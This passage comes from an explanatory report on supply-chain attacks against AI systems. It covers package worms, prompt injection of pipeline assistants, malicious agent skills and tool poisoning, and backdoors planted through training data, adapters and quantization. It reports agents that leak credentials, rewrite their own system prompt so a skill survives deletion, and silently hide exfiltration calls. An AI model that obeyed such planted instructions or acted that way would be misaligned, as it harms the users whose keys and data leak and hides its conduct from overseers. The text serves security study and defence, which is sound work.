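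The reconstruction starts from files that investigators believe the attackers collected. In SOCRadar's analysis, a high-confidence match links a file to an organisation through the identity of the build machine and the email domains of people who committed code. Such a match means that the file came from that organisation's systems, not that it contained a working credential or that anyone used one. Volkswagen, for example, appears in the data with 2,242 pipeline runs and no secrets. Another entry has 3,459 secrets from only six files, and SOCRadar notes that a high count can come from a single long printout of a machine's settings.

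SOCRadar also describes the 434,000 as captured files, while CloudSEK describes them as pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, so the number of separate pipelines is probably much smaller.

SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisation records and found that 2,085 of them (95 percent) showed collection before 24 March. The malicious LiteLLM packages did not exist at that point. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy version appeared, which makes Trivy the likely source of most of the exposure. Reports that attribute the exposure of all 2,500 organisations to LiteLLM are therefore misleading.

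The remaining 103 records are not a count of LiteLLM's victims either. The data come from build systems, while many of the 119,000 downloads may have gone to laptops and ordinary servers. An organisation exposed through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM five days later. SOCRadar treats the data as a sample rather than a census.

The evidence is stronger for at least one break-in. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

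The campaign was not aimed at AI companies in particular. Trend Micro, a security firm, judges that it reached LiteLLM incidentally, through LiteLLM's developer tools, and that LiteLLM proved valuable because a gateway holds so many keys. The October attacker, by contrast, searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models.

### Worms that spread through publishing rights

According to the monitoring company Datadog, TeamPCP's campaign reached Trivy, npm, Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx before it reached LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, it reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. According to PyPI, attackers in such campaigns use the tokens stolen in each round to infect more packages.

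A *worm* carries out this cycle automatically. When it finds a publishing token on a developer's computer or in a build job, it looks up which packages the token can publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions. When users install the new versions, the worm starts again on their machines.

How quickly it spreads depends on the number of machines that install an infected release before the registry removes it, the share of those machines with a usable token, and the number of packages each token can publish. Suppose 300 machines install the release, 2 percent of them hold a token, and each token covers five packages. The worm then infects

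300 × 0.02 × 5 = 30

further packages. If the registry removes the release in a tenth of the time, the result is three. The worm still grows at three, and it dies out only if the average falls below one. These inputs are invented, and overlap between the packages would lower the result. The 2 percent is not far-fetched, however. In SOCRadar's data, 55 of the 2,188 organisations, or 2.5 percent, had exposed tokens for Docker, a system for building and distributing container images.

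Build servers are especially useful to a worm because they publish packages. Even after a registry removes the infected packages, the worm or its operator can use any stolen token that still works to infect them again.

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido discovered one of the larger outbreaks, an attack they called "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to a notice LiteLLM published for its users, the attack placed malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. One of the two PyPI packages was the official Python package for calling the models of Mistral AI, a French AI developer. The malware ran when a program imported the package. LiteLLM was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not use the package. CPO Magazine describes Shai-Hulud as a self-propagating worm and links it to TeamPCP.

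A worm can publish packages in two ways that leave different evidence. If it copies a permanent token and uploads a package from elsewhere, the package lacks the provenance attestation that the project's workflow would normally produce. PyPI points out that users can notice this. If the worm runs inside the approved publishing job, it may be able to request a short-lived token and publish through the official route. The package can then carry a valid attestation that correctly names the workflow that built it. The October release of LiteLLM shows the same problem with a signature, though a person directed that attack step by step.

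### Steering a pipeline with text

Attackers can sometimes run commands in a workflow without a stolen token. Many workflows start when an outsider opens a bug report or proposes a change, and they may process text that the outsider wrote. PyPI warns that attackers have put commands in the titles of proposed changes and in branch names. If a workflow copies a title into a command line, the server may execute part of the title as a command. Developers can prevent this by passing the title as a separate value, which the server handles only as data.

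That remedy does not work for an AI assistant in the pipeline, such as one that sorts bug reports, answers questions or reviews proposed changes. The assistant has to read the outsider's text to do its job, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow.

Suppose the wholesaler publishes part of its invoice software as open source and has an assistant label new bug reports. A stranger files a report asking the assistant to install a "diagnostic package" before it replies. If the assistant complies and has permission to run commands, the stranger's code runs inside the wholesaler's pipeline. The fraudulent invoice was also prompt injection, but it threatened only the wholesaler's own payment. Here, if the stranger gains the publishing rights, they can put malware on the machines of everyone who installs the next release.

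The damage depends on what the assistant's job can access. An assistant that can only add labels is a poor target. Separating the assistant from the release job helps less if the two jobs share stored files, as build jobs often do to save time. The attacker's code could alter a shared file, which the release job might later use while it has full publishing rights.

Agents can also have far more access than their tasks require. The agents on LiteLLM's experimental platform only had to propose code changes, but their token could turn off the restrictions on the releaser. The October attacker used a leaked key to get that token. If the agents could read the token, someone able to insert instructions into an agent's input might have obtained it without a key.

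In the Trivy case, the AI agent, Hackerbot-claw, was on the attacking side. It stole a token from an ordinary workflow that used GitHub's pull_request_target trigger, and the theft would have worked whether or not Trivy had an AI assistant of its own. PyPI advises projects to avoid this trigger because it is difficult to use securely. Open-source projects usually publish their workflow files, so an agent can search many repositories for the same mistake before breaking into any of them.

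## Malicious skills and tool servers

An agent has a reason to obey a skill or tool description, because somebody at the company installed the skill or connected the tool, and the text exists to tell the agent how to work. It has no such reason to obey text from strangers, such as the bug reports it sorts. An attacker who writes a skill or tool description can therefore cause harm without any malicious code.

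### How the text reaches the model

An agent usually starts a task with only a short description of each installed skill. If a description looks useful, the agent loads the skill's full instructions into the model's context, as Koc, Rivera and colleagues explain in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). The instructions can point to further files, which the agent opens only when it needs them. This arrangement, called progressive discovery, keeps the context short, but someone who reads only the main instruction file has not checked the whole skill.

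When an agent follows instructions in a malicious skill, it acts with its own permissions. According to the security firm Snyk (2026), a skill for the agent program OpenClaw can use the agent's access to run commands, change files, read stored credentials and send messages. The skill can also write to the agent's long-term memory, so its influence may outlast the session.

A tool server sends its tool descriptions when the agent connects, and the agent's software passes them to the model. The model may treat a description as an instruction, even if the agent never calls that tool.

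### Where the harm can be

Bundling harmful code with a working skill is the method closest to ordinary package malware. The security firm Koi (2026) found two such skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Both were advertised as tools for searching a prediction market and contained what looked like working search code. One extra command, around line 180, ran during a normal search and gave the attacker an interactive session on the user's machine. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

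Other skills do harm through their instructions alone. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a skill called money-radar, which offered advice on foreign banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside server before answering any financial question, and to always use the affiliate links in that list. The publisher earned commissions on advertising that looked to users like expert advice.

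Researchers call the equivalent attack on tool servers *tool poisoning*. Suppose the wholesaler connects a currency converter whose description contains an instruction to include the full invoice with every request. The converter's code can be harmless because it only has to store what the agent sends.

An attacker can also wait until a component has passed its checks before introducing malicious content. The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a harmless test skill that linked to content elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and then replaced the content behind the link. Pinning the skill to a hash would not have helped, because the attack does not require changing the skill file. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill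 got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, though Hoppe points out that the company sells security products.

Snyk found that 2.9 percent of all ClawHub skills, and 21 percent of those it had confirmed as malicious, fetched content at run time that could control the agent. A publisher can also change the skill itself. The security firm ESET warns that a developer could make a useful skill malicious for one day and change it back before anyone notices. A tool server can send a new tool description after the user has approved the old one, an attack known as a "rug pull".

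Finally, one component can change how the agent uses another. The currency converter's description might include an instruction to send every payment to a "verification account" first. The agent would then give the bank's tool the wrong account number, and the tool would process it correctly. Someone investigating the payment would probably start with the bank's tool and find nothing wrong. A skill can also replace another component. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, one real skill uninstalled the skill-creator built into Anthropic's Claude and put a copycat in its place without telling the user. A second skill included instructions for the agent to rewrite its own system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if somebody deleted it.

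### The ClawHub campaign

In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub by uploading a single text file. ClawHub did not review or sign skills. Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and judged 341 malicious. Of these, 335 apparently came from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They had names suggesting cryptocurrency tools, video summaries or automatic updates, and 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line program.

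The skills in this campaign claimed to need another program to work. They told Windows users to download it in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners cannot open, and Mac users to copy a command from a web page into their terminal. Both methods installed malware that stole passwords and other credentials. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found such a fake prerequisite in 607 (86.3 percent) of the 703 malicious skills it studied from ClawHub. It concludes that most of these attacks are older supply-chain abuse in a new setting. That seems right, since the instruction to paste a command into a terminal could also have deceived someone who wasn't using an agent.

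Researchers published very different totals:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Around 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 confirmed malicious, 534 with a critical issue |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | No total reported | At least 1,184 malicious |
| Koi | 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious |

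*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports the Antiy figure and adds that twelve accounts published the 1,184 skills, with 677 coming from a single account. Such counts depend heavily on how researchers treat copies. Snyk, for example, counts a skill again if it reappears under a new name or author.

Snyk's count of 76 is low because its team confirmed each case by hand and did not have time to review everything its detectors had flagged, according to its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026). The growth of the marketplace explains why Koi's count rose, but not why Antiy reported a higher one eleven days earlier. Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

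Snyk's results do not support the "1467 malicious payloads" in its headline. That figure counts skills with a security flaw of any severity, including those where a developer carelessly left keys in the text.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, reported almost 7,000 downloads of one account's skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* gives 7,743 for a single skill. A download infected no one unless the user or the agent then installed the fake prerequisite. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to push their skills above legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, so some of the downloads may not have involved a user.

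### The cloned Paperclip skills

A campaign in July 2026 combined several of these methods to target Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own set of skills. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the Paperclip repository on 2 July under a very similar organisation name. On 5 July, the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Their text was still identical to the original.

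The attacker changed the skills on 11 July by adding a malicious setup document in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and they told the agent to open the setup document only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Some did this indirectly by referring the agent to another skill in the set. The document told the agent to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for credentials. It also presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned against the genuine package.

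The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI that month. Security researchers identified the first in under two hours and the second within one. The skills, by contrast, remained available for 22 days after the change and repeatedly appeared on the registry's list of trending skills. Their harmful step was a line in a setup guide, which is harder to recognise as malware than a credential stealer inside a package. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them, but users must delete the copies on their machines themselves, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

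By 2 August the skills had accumulated more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity Labs stresses that this is a sum over several skills and does not count separate users. The registry's own figures suggest how large the overlap was. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and the six listed skills had 46,600 together. Six skills with 7,800 installs each would have had 46,800, so the counters were almost equal, as they would be if most people installed the whole set at once. Applying the same ratio to the final total gives

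1,700,000 / 6 ≈ 283,000,

which is close to the nearly 300,000 installs that several of the skills displayed individually.

Zenity Labs does not know how many machines ran the malware. Even the 283,000 figure includes people who installed the clean version and never updated, repeated installations by the same user or build server, and agents that never had a reason to open the setup document.

Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills in the same research. According to The Next Web, more than 30 percent of the dangerous ones used Claude Code or OpenClaw to install malware. The attackers had also reserved hundreds of empty package names, presumably for later use.

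### An experiment with poisoned examples

These campaigns show that attackers can distribute malicious skills, but not how often agents carry out the instructions in them. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured this for coding agents. They hid harmful steps in the code examples and configuration templates of a skill's documentation. A coding agent tends to copy such examples into its own program and run it, so the skill needs no explicit instruction to do anything suspicious.

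Security experts wrote 81 such skills by hand, and a language model expanded them to 1,070, covering 15 categories of attack. The researchers tested all of them on eight combinations of agent framework and model. In each test, the user made a routine request to process a file with the skill. The researchers recorded whether the agent refused, wrote the harmful code without running it, or ran it.

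Across the eight combinations, agents wrote or ran the harmful code in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of tests and ran it in 2.3 to 27.1 percent. The lowest figure in the first range is probably too low, because 61 percent of the tests in that combination ended in technical errors, which the researchers counted as failed attacks. Two of the models show how much the framework matters:

| Model | Framework | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it |
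|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Claude Code | 16.8% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | OpenHands | 33.5% | 27.1% |

Claude Code reviews an agent's actions, while OpenHands relied on the model's own safety training. Claude Code seems to have prevented a good deal of harm with Sonnet too, since Sonnet ran the harmful code 25 times there and 115 times in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues conclude that the difference between the frameworks barely affects a strongly trained model such as Sonnet, but they base this on only the five skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code and ran in OpenHands. Most of the other additional runs in OpenHands must involve skills for which Sonnet had already written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the two frameworks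 differ in many other ways.

As a baseline, the team gave Sonnet in Claude Code the same attacks as direct orders, and it carried out none of them. Only one of the 1,070 skills succeeded with all three models tested in Claude Code. That skill made a small change to a settings file, adding the attacker's server as a source of Python packages. All three models treated this as routine setup, although it would let the attacker supply ordinary malicious packages later.

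The scanner SkillScan flagged 90.7 percent of the skills. Of the 99 it missed, 27 (2.5 percent of all the skills) also got past a model's defences. The researchers did not report how many harmless skills the scanner would flag, which a marketplace would need to know before blocking skills automatically. The vendors confirmed four vulnerabilities that the team reported, and two vendors released fixes. In the follow-up test, warning OpenHands that repository content is untrusted led it to refuse all three attacks that had succeeded without the warning, but three cases are too few to establish how well the warning works.

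### An experiment with no code at all

A month later, *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed even the code examples. Its skills described the harmful action in prose, as if it were a company's compliance rule, and left the agent to write the program, so the skill file contained no harmful code for a scanner to find.

The team wrote twelve skills and paired each with 50 harmless tasks, for 600 tests on each of nine combinations of framework and model. Half of the skills were designed to steal the machine's environment variables, where programs often store keys. A theft counted as complete only if the team's server received all the targeted data. The other half were designed to make the agent download and run outside code, and the team confirmed success from activity records in the isolated test environment.

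Complete theft succeeded in 28 to 77.67 percent of the relevant tests, and agents ran outside code in 2.67 to 67.33 percent. GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the highest rate of theft. MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenClaw was the most likely to run outside code. GLM-5 ran it in more than half of the tests in OpenClaw but hardly ever in Claude Code, which again suggests that the framework matters.

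Liu and colleagues argue that models with more safety training are more vulnerable because they have learned to respect compliance rules. The evidence is weak. GPT-5.4 mini leaked the most data on average, but it ran outside code less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax also often sent harmless system details instead of the keys, apparently because it misunderstood the vague wording. Better models may therefore leak more because they interpret the text more accurately, rather than because of their safety training.

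Neither SkillScan nor LLM Guard, a tool that classifies text by its apparent intent, flagged any of the twelve skills. They detected 91.61 and 99.81 percent, respectively, of skills with poisoned examples, like those in the April study. Twelve is a small sample, and a scanner that catches 22 percent of such skills would miss every one in a random sample of twelve about one time in twenty. But the team designed these skills to avoid detection, and an attacker could do the same by testing drafts against public scanners before publishing.

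The team also had a language model rewrite skills after failed attempts. In 60 tests that had failed in Claude Code, the success rate in the best round was 31.67 percent with GLM-5 and 18.33 percent with GPT-5.4 mini. GLM-5's best round was the first, which in the published algorithm runs the skills before any rewriting. That result may therefore be due more to a second attempt than to better wording.

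Both experiments began with the malicious skill already loaded, so their rates do not account for the difficulty of getting someone to install it. The rates were also measured on particular versions of models and frameworks from the first half of 2026.

### What the marketplaces changed

After the reports in February, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through about seventy antivirus engines, and with its own automated review, ClawScan. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it classifies as malicious. In June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose scanner SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared these checks on 67,453 skills from 31 May. ClawHub's review classified 206 (0.3 percent) as malicious, whereas Koi had found 12 percent in its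 first audit.

Removing the early campaign probably explains part of this drop, but the two percentages are not directly comparable. Koi's researchers checked their findings themselves, while a language model produced nearly all of ClawHub's verdicts. That model also classified 25,504 skills (38 percent of the total) as "suspicious", far more than a small team could review by hand.

The scanners rarely agreed, and 81.9 percent of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of them. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged only 14, but SkillSpector flagged three quarters of the suspicious skills. VirusTotal checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector checks for risky instructions and permissions, so neither can replace the other.

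Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One, money-radar, contained no conventional malware. Another directed agents to pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that let its operator buy a new token before everyone else. Two others delivered password stealers to Macs using the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, three months after Koi had described it publicly. The fifth hid its malware in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

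Removal is often temporary. On 3 February, ClawHub took down the skill with 7,743 downloads, but the attacker republished it under a new name the same day, and it gained nearly 100 more installs. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET's count of malicious skills across several public repositories rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 in the first half of 2026. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another count by the security company Acronis.

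Malicious skills have also appeared on other marketplaces. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises a campaign that AIR described on 26 November. The attacker published "improved" copies of popular skills, bundled with a genuine, validly signed program that loaded a malicious file from the same folder. AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories, 413 of which were copies that remained after the original account was gone from GitHub. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

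Anthropic started scanning add-ons for Claude in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 users. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that the company tells everyone else to read the code themselves. Anyone checking the cloned Paperclip skills this way would have had to follow the references from file to file until they reached the setup document, and do so again after every update.

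## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

A reviewer can find the harmful lines in a malicious skill by reading it, but can't find a model's backdoor this way because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in these numbers from malicious code hidden in a model file, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

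### How training creates a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a second loss, computed on inputs that contain the trigger:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over clean examples + λ × average of ℓ(f_θ(x ⊕ t), y*) over triggered examples

Here θ is the model's weights, f_θ(x) is its output on input x, y is the correct output, and ℓ is the error on one example. The first term keeps the model useful on ordinary inputs. In the second term, the attacker inserts the trigger t into the input and replaces y with y*, the output the attacker wants. λ determines how much the second term counts.

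An attacker who trains the model can choose λ freely. One who can only add k poisoned examples to a dataset with n clean ones gets λ = k/n, if training weights every example equally. If the model runs an agent, y* can be an action, such as sending the wholesaler's bank details to a stranger's server.

An effective backdoor scores high on two measures. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

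In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a small model to distinguish harmless prompts from prompt injections. A company might download this kind of filter to protect an agent. The clean training set had 546 examples, to which Lelle added prompt injections that began with a reference to a particular internet standard and were labelled harmless.

| Poisoned examples added | Correct answers in the ordinary test | Triggered injections labelled harmless |
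|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 of 116 | 1 of 60 |
| 10 | 112 of 116 | 1 of 60 |
| 25 | 111 of 116 | 60 of 60 |

With 25 poisoned examples, λ is 25/546, or about 0.05. The filter then lets through every injection that starts with the reference, yet it scores the same as the clean filter on the ordinary test. The jump between 10 and 25 is less abrupt than it looks in the table. In repeated runs, the average success rate rose from 31 percent with 15 poisoned examples to 94 percent with 24.

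Testing the model on more ordinary inputs would hardly help detect a backdoor. If one such input in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 inputs misses it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

### Poisoning the text that models learn from

Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to follow instructions. Researchers experimenting on pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, large models are well protected, because even a small share of their training text is more than an attacker could supply.

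Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and in the main runs the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

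With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 word pieces, the units in which models process text, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned from about 260 billion of them. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 percent.

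At a rate of 0.1 percent, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number needed stays nearly constant across model sizes, probably because two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also learn more from each example.

The figure of 250 documents is for a backdoor that only makes the model output gibberish, which an attacker could use to disrupt a service but not to steal anything. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after the trigger, and this backdoor weakened when they continued training on clean text. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they left backdoors in agents to future work.

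A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team made up largely of Anthropic researchers and fellows, took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The attack succeeded if the agent issued a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address. Since the attacker can change the script at any time, one memorised command is enough for many different attacks.

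The team compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on the targeted company's machines. The team also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated this rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair.

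Documents that stated the rule worked far better than imitated conversations. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack using these documents succeeded 92.7 percent of the time when the trigger was the file path and 10.5 percent when it was the rare string, compared with 3.2 and 0 percent for imitated conversations. The poisoned models matched clean ones on general tests and almost never issued the command when a prompt contained no trigger.

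These success rates count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, 92.7 percent would correspond to a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt, and 10.5 percent to about one success in 300 attempts. The average rates per attempt would be higher if successes cluster on certain prompts. This measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but a rate of 92.7 percent does not mean that the agent obeys in nine out of ten attempts.

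The experiment also doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor in an agent. In a single run with 2,500 short documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 word pieces, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably made models produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The more complex behaviour and the additional clean training evidently made the attack much harder. But the low-rate runs used only the rare string, the weaker of the two triggers, so the file path might have worked better.

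### Getting the text into the training data

Poisoned text has an effect only if developers collect it and their filters let it through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments that an automated account posts on other people's websites. They found comment systems on 3.4 percent of a sample of crawled pages. When they replaced existing comments in stored copies of such pages with their own text, 71.9 percent of the insertions survived the conversion to plain text. About 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove foreign-language and low-quality pages. Together this gives

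0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The same analysis ruled out advertisements, whose text does not appear in what crawlers save.

The estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. It counts every page with a comment system as open, so accounting for moderators and spam filters would lower it. The inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 study were many times longer, so 250 comments may not have the same effect as 250 documents. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions.

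Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models adopted the preference, but instruction training on clean data weakened it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was stronger in larger models, even after clean training. The two studies used different poisons and training recipes, and their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so neither is a firm basis for predictions about the largest models.

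### Poisoning what agents learn from

Attacking an agent's own training takes fewer examples. Developers often *fine-tune* a model for agent work by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This dataset typically consists of *traces*, step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Since human demonstrations are expensive, many developers train a cheaper model on traces produced by a strong "teacher" agent.

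In *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 study for the software company ServiceNow, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues tested three points of attack. In the first, the attacker supplies poisoned traces. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, the attacker controls only a website or tool that the teacher uses while recording. The attacker hides instructions there to perform a harmful action, and the recording of the teacher following them becomes training data.

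Suppose the wholesaler has a teacher agent practise on suppliers' order pages. One page contains hidden instructions to send the order details to an outside address. The teacher follows them and then completes the order, so the recording looks like a success. The invoice agent trained on this recording may later do the same, even though the attacker never had access to the wholesaler's data.

The team used two standard benchmarks, one for customer service with tools and one for web browsing. An attack counted as successful if the agent sent confidential information to the attacker's server.

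| Point of attack | Poisoned examples | Success, customer service | Success, web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training traces | 100 (2.5%) and 454 (1%) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Base model, then clean fine-tuning | 50% and 25% of the data used to plant the backdoor | over 90% | 100% |
| Website or tool used by the teacher | 200 (5%) and 1,242 (2.3%) | 100% | 91.7% |

In the customer-service test, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced a 1 percent success rate, but about twenty more made success nearly certain. The backdoored base models had received far more poisoned data than a cautious attacker would need, which may have made their backdoors unusually durable.

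In the third attack, the trigger was the hidden instruction itself. To separate the effect of the poisoned training from ordinary prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to agents without that training. It worked on 17 percent of the customer-service tasks and 41 percent of the web tasks, while training on the teacher's mistakes made it work almost every time.

In their ServiceNow article *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin wrote that the backdoored agents improved on normal tasks. The paper supports this only in comparison with models that had received no fine-tuning. Agents trained on clean traces did about as well as those trained on poisoned ones, so the improvement came from the training rather than the poison.

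Most of the defences failed. Four guardrail models, which are trained to recognise harmful content, screened the traces before fine-tuning. When the attacker had supplied the traces directly, none of the models caught more than 8 percent of the poisoned ones. One also flagged 52 percent of the harmless customer-service traces, apparently because these contain addresses and card numbers. Sending data to a server is a normal step in many tasks, so a filter that checks only that step cannot distinguish transfers the user wanted from those the user did not.

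One guardrail did better against the poisoned websites. It caught 69 percent of the affected traces, which still contained the attacker's instruction, and raised no false alarms. It missed about 380 poisoned traces, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough for an attack because 225 had produced some successes in an earlier test. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and they did not train an agent on the filtered data, so the screening may have helped more than they suggest.

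Further training did not remove the backdoor either. When the team rewarded a poisoned agent for completing clean tasks, its success on normal tasks rose from 35 to 45 percent, but the backdoor still worked almost every time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, which it can do while leaking data. Training that never includes the trigger also does not teach the model to stop responding to it.

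*BadAgent* (2024) had already shown that agents can carry such backdoors. It fine-tuned agents to perform covert operations, such as downloading a malicious program, when a trigger appeared in the user's request or in something the agent encountered while working. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment, SilentCall, in which the trigger was the date. Once the system clock reached a chosen year, the agent added a call that sent out credentials when handling at least 99.6 percent of the relevant requests, and it never mentioned the call in its replies. A company that tested such a model the year before and kept using it would not find the backdoor before it activated.

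### Add-on adapters

Many developers customise a model by adding an *adapter*, a small file of changes to the weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter supplies two much smaller tables, B and A, for a weight table W in the model, which then computes with W + BA. The original model stays the same, so a buyer who checks its hash will find nothing wrong even if the adapter contains a backdoor. Lelle's poisoned filter was a LoRA adapter.

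*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes LoRATK, an attack that merges a backdoor adapter with a useful one from the open-source community, so the attacker does not need to train the useful one. The two adapters change different parts of the model, so they hardly interfere with each other, and accuracy on the useful task changes by about one percentage point or less. The attacker can therefore train the backdoor once, merge it into many popular adapters, and republish them.

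### Backdoors that appear after compression

Companies often compress a model before using it to save memory and computing time. The usual method, *quantization*, rounds each weight to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.5. An attacker who trains the whole model can look for weights that make it behave well as published but maliciously after rounding, so that compression acts as the trigger. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes such an attack on GGUF, a file format for compressed models.

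*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) considers a model published for military or analytical work that passes its security tests but becomes harmful when users compress it for their own devices. The attack is most likely to go undetected if the errors resemble the ordinary weaknesses of a compressed model. Compression can also trigger backdoors in image classifiers. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated an older attack of this kind and obtained success rates above 90 percent after the weights were reduced from 32 to 8 bits.

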